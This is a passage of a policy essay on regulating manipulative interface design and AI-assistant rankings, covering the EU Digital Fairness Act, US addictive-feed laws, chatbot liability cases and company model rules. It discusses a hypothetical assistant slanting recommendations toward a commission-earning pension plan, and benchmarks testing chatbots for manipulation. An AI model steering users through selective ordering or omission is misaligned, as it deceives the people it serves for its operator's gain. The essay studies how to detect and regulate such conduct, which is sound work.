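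The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would avoid some of these difficulties. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would extend a ban much like the DSA's Article 25 to every trader with an online interface, including a shop's own website. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Act, and its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

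The proposal would also ban ten designs outright, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a power for the Commission to extend the list, but think it should cover offline practices too. The list makes enforcement much simpler because an official who finds a pre-ticked add-on doesn't have to show that it changed anyone's decision. It works best for designs that are visible on a single screen, while a ranking that learns from Dana's clicks is harder to ban this way.

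The proposal mainly requires an off switch for addictive features, including autoplay and some interactions with AI. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that this leaves users to protect themselves. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. The evidence on defaults suggests that the choice of default matters a great deal, since few people may ever use the switch.

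The other proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Regulators could check compliance by looking at which signals the system uses, without proving that the feed harmed a particular child.

### Feeds, buttons and speech in the United States

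New York and California took a similar approach in 2024, when both passed laws restricting "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent consents. The laws define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user or the user's device. They allow feeds that show posts from followed accounts in chronological order. An investigator needs to show that the system used a child's data, but not that it changed the child. But the laws also restrict personalised feeds that benefit children, such as one full of mathematics lessons.

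In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in *NetChoice v. Bonta* but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes on a post.

Much of the federal action involving adults has concerned deceptive interfaces. The Federal Trade Commission reached a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon in September 2025 after accusing the company of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Earlier, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led *Fortnite* players to make purchases they didn't want. In both cases, investigators could photograph the screens, and customers had unwanted charges on their cards. When a slanted ranking leads a customer to buy the wrong thing, though, the charge is for something she chose.

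Courts also have to decide whether a feed is a product, which can be defective, or speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The Court left open how to treat a feed that responds only to how users behave. A ranking may be less likely to count as anyone's speech the more it simply follows Dana's clicks.

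Calling a ranking the company's own speech can help the company under the First Amendment but hurt it under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and therefore fell outside that protection. But another appeals court held in 2025 that Section 230 barred a claim about Facebook's ranking.

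Plaintiffs have increasingly avoided both laws by suing over design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about how their apps' design had affected a young woman. Several companies have settled other claims. European officials told journalists that TikTok's settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into its recommender system as their own case does.

Similar arguments now arise about chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge let product liability claims proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

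A sentence recommending Plan K to Dana is the easiest evidence to collect, but it may be the hardest to sue over if courts treat it as the expression of an idea. A preselected box is easier to describe as a defective design. False commercial claims get much less protection, however, so an untrue statement about K's fees should still be open to challenge.

### What companies tell their models to do

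AI companies also publish their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering include manipulation, concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, rules out hidden agendas and false impressions created through true statements or selective emphasis. It suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It also asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

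Under both documents, then, an answer can mislead by what it leaves out. This is hard to apply to a short list, because any list of three plans omits the other six. Whether the omission is selective depends on why the model chose those three, which Dana may not know and the model may be unable to report. The rules also apply only to the model, so a company could use one that describes the plans honestly and still preselect Plan K on the form.

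Published tests focus more on persuasive text than on lists of options. OpenAI has tested whether its models could change people's minds in arguments from an online debating forum and whether one model could persuade another to hand over money. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, leaving it mainly to usage rules and other safeguards. The EU's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks they should assess. But the code is voluntary and concerned with large-scale harm, so a developer could follow it even if its model favoured one pension over others.

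Outside researchers have come closer to testing the choice environment. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) has 660 prompts that test chatbots for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including favouring their maker's products. The brand study by Malthouse and colleagues measured omission and position directly, and the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues compared placement with persuasion. A company could run tests like these before every release to check which options its assistant names, in what order, and whether either changes when the company stands to earn a commission.

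### What full access would leave unsolved

If an auditor could inspect everything the company behind Dana's assistant holds, she could replay the lists, search the conversations and run experiments. Most of the difficulty of auditing rankings would then disappear, which suggests that it comes more from a lack of access and records than from this mode of influence itself.

She would still have to decide what to compare the company's order with. K comes first in 60% of lists. It would come first in 15% if there were no commission, in 11% if the order were random, and in none if the company sorted by fee and K were the third cheapest. The company has raised K's share of first places by 45, 49 or 60 percentage points, depending on the comparison. She could not identify the right comparison by collecting more data, because every list has some order. A rule could settle the matter by setting a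 baseline, such as sorting by fee, and requiring companies to justify departures from it.

Access to conversations would help auditors less with the hardest cases. False claims and undisclosed commissions would be easy to find, but an honest argument that plays down K's drawbacks would look much like good advice, because any short explanation has to leave something out. Some of the secrecy is also worth keeping, because an auditor who could read every conversation would learn a great deal about users.

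If a thousand customers gave researchers their saved conversations, the researchers could compare the assistant's advice without the company's help, though volunteers might not be typical. For rankings, the law could require companies to record the options they considered and let users export that record. People who want to challenge a ranking would then have something closer to a transcript.
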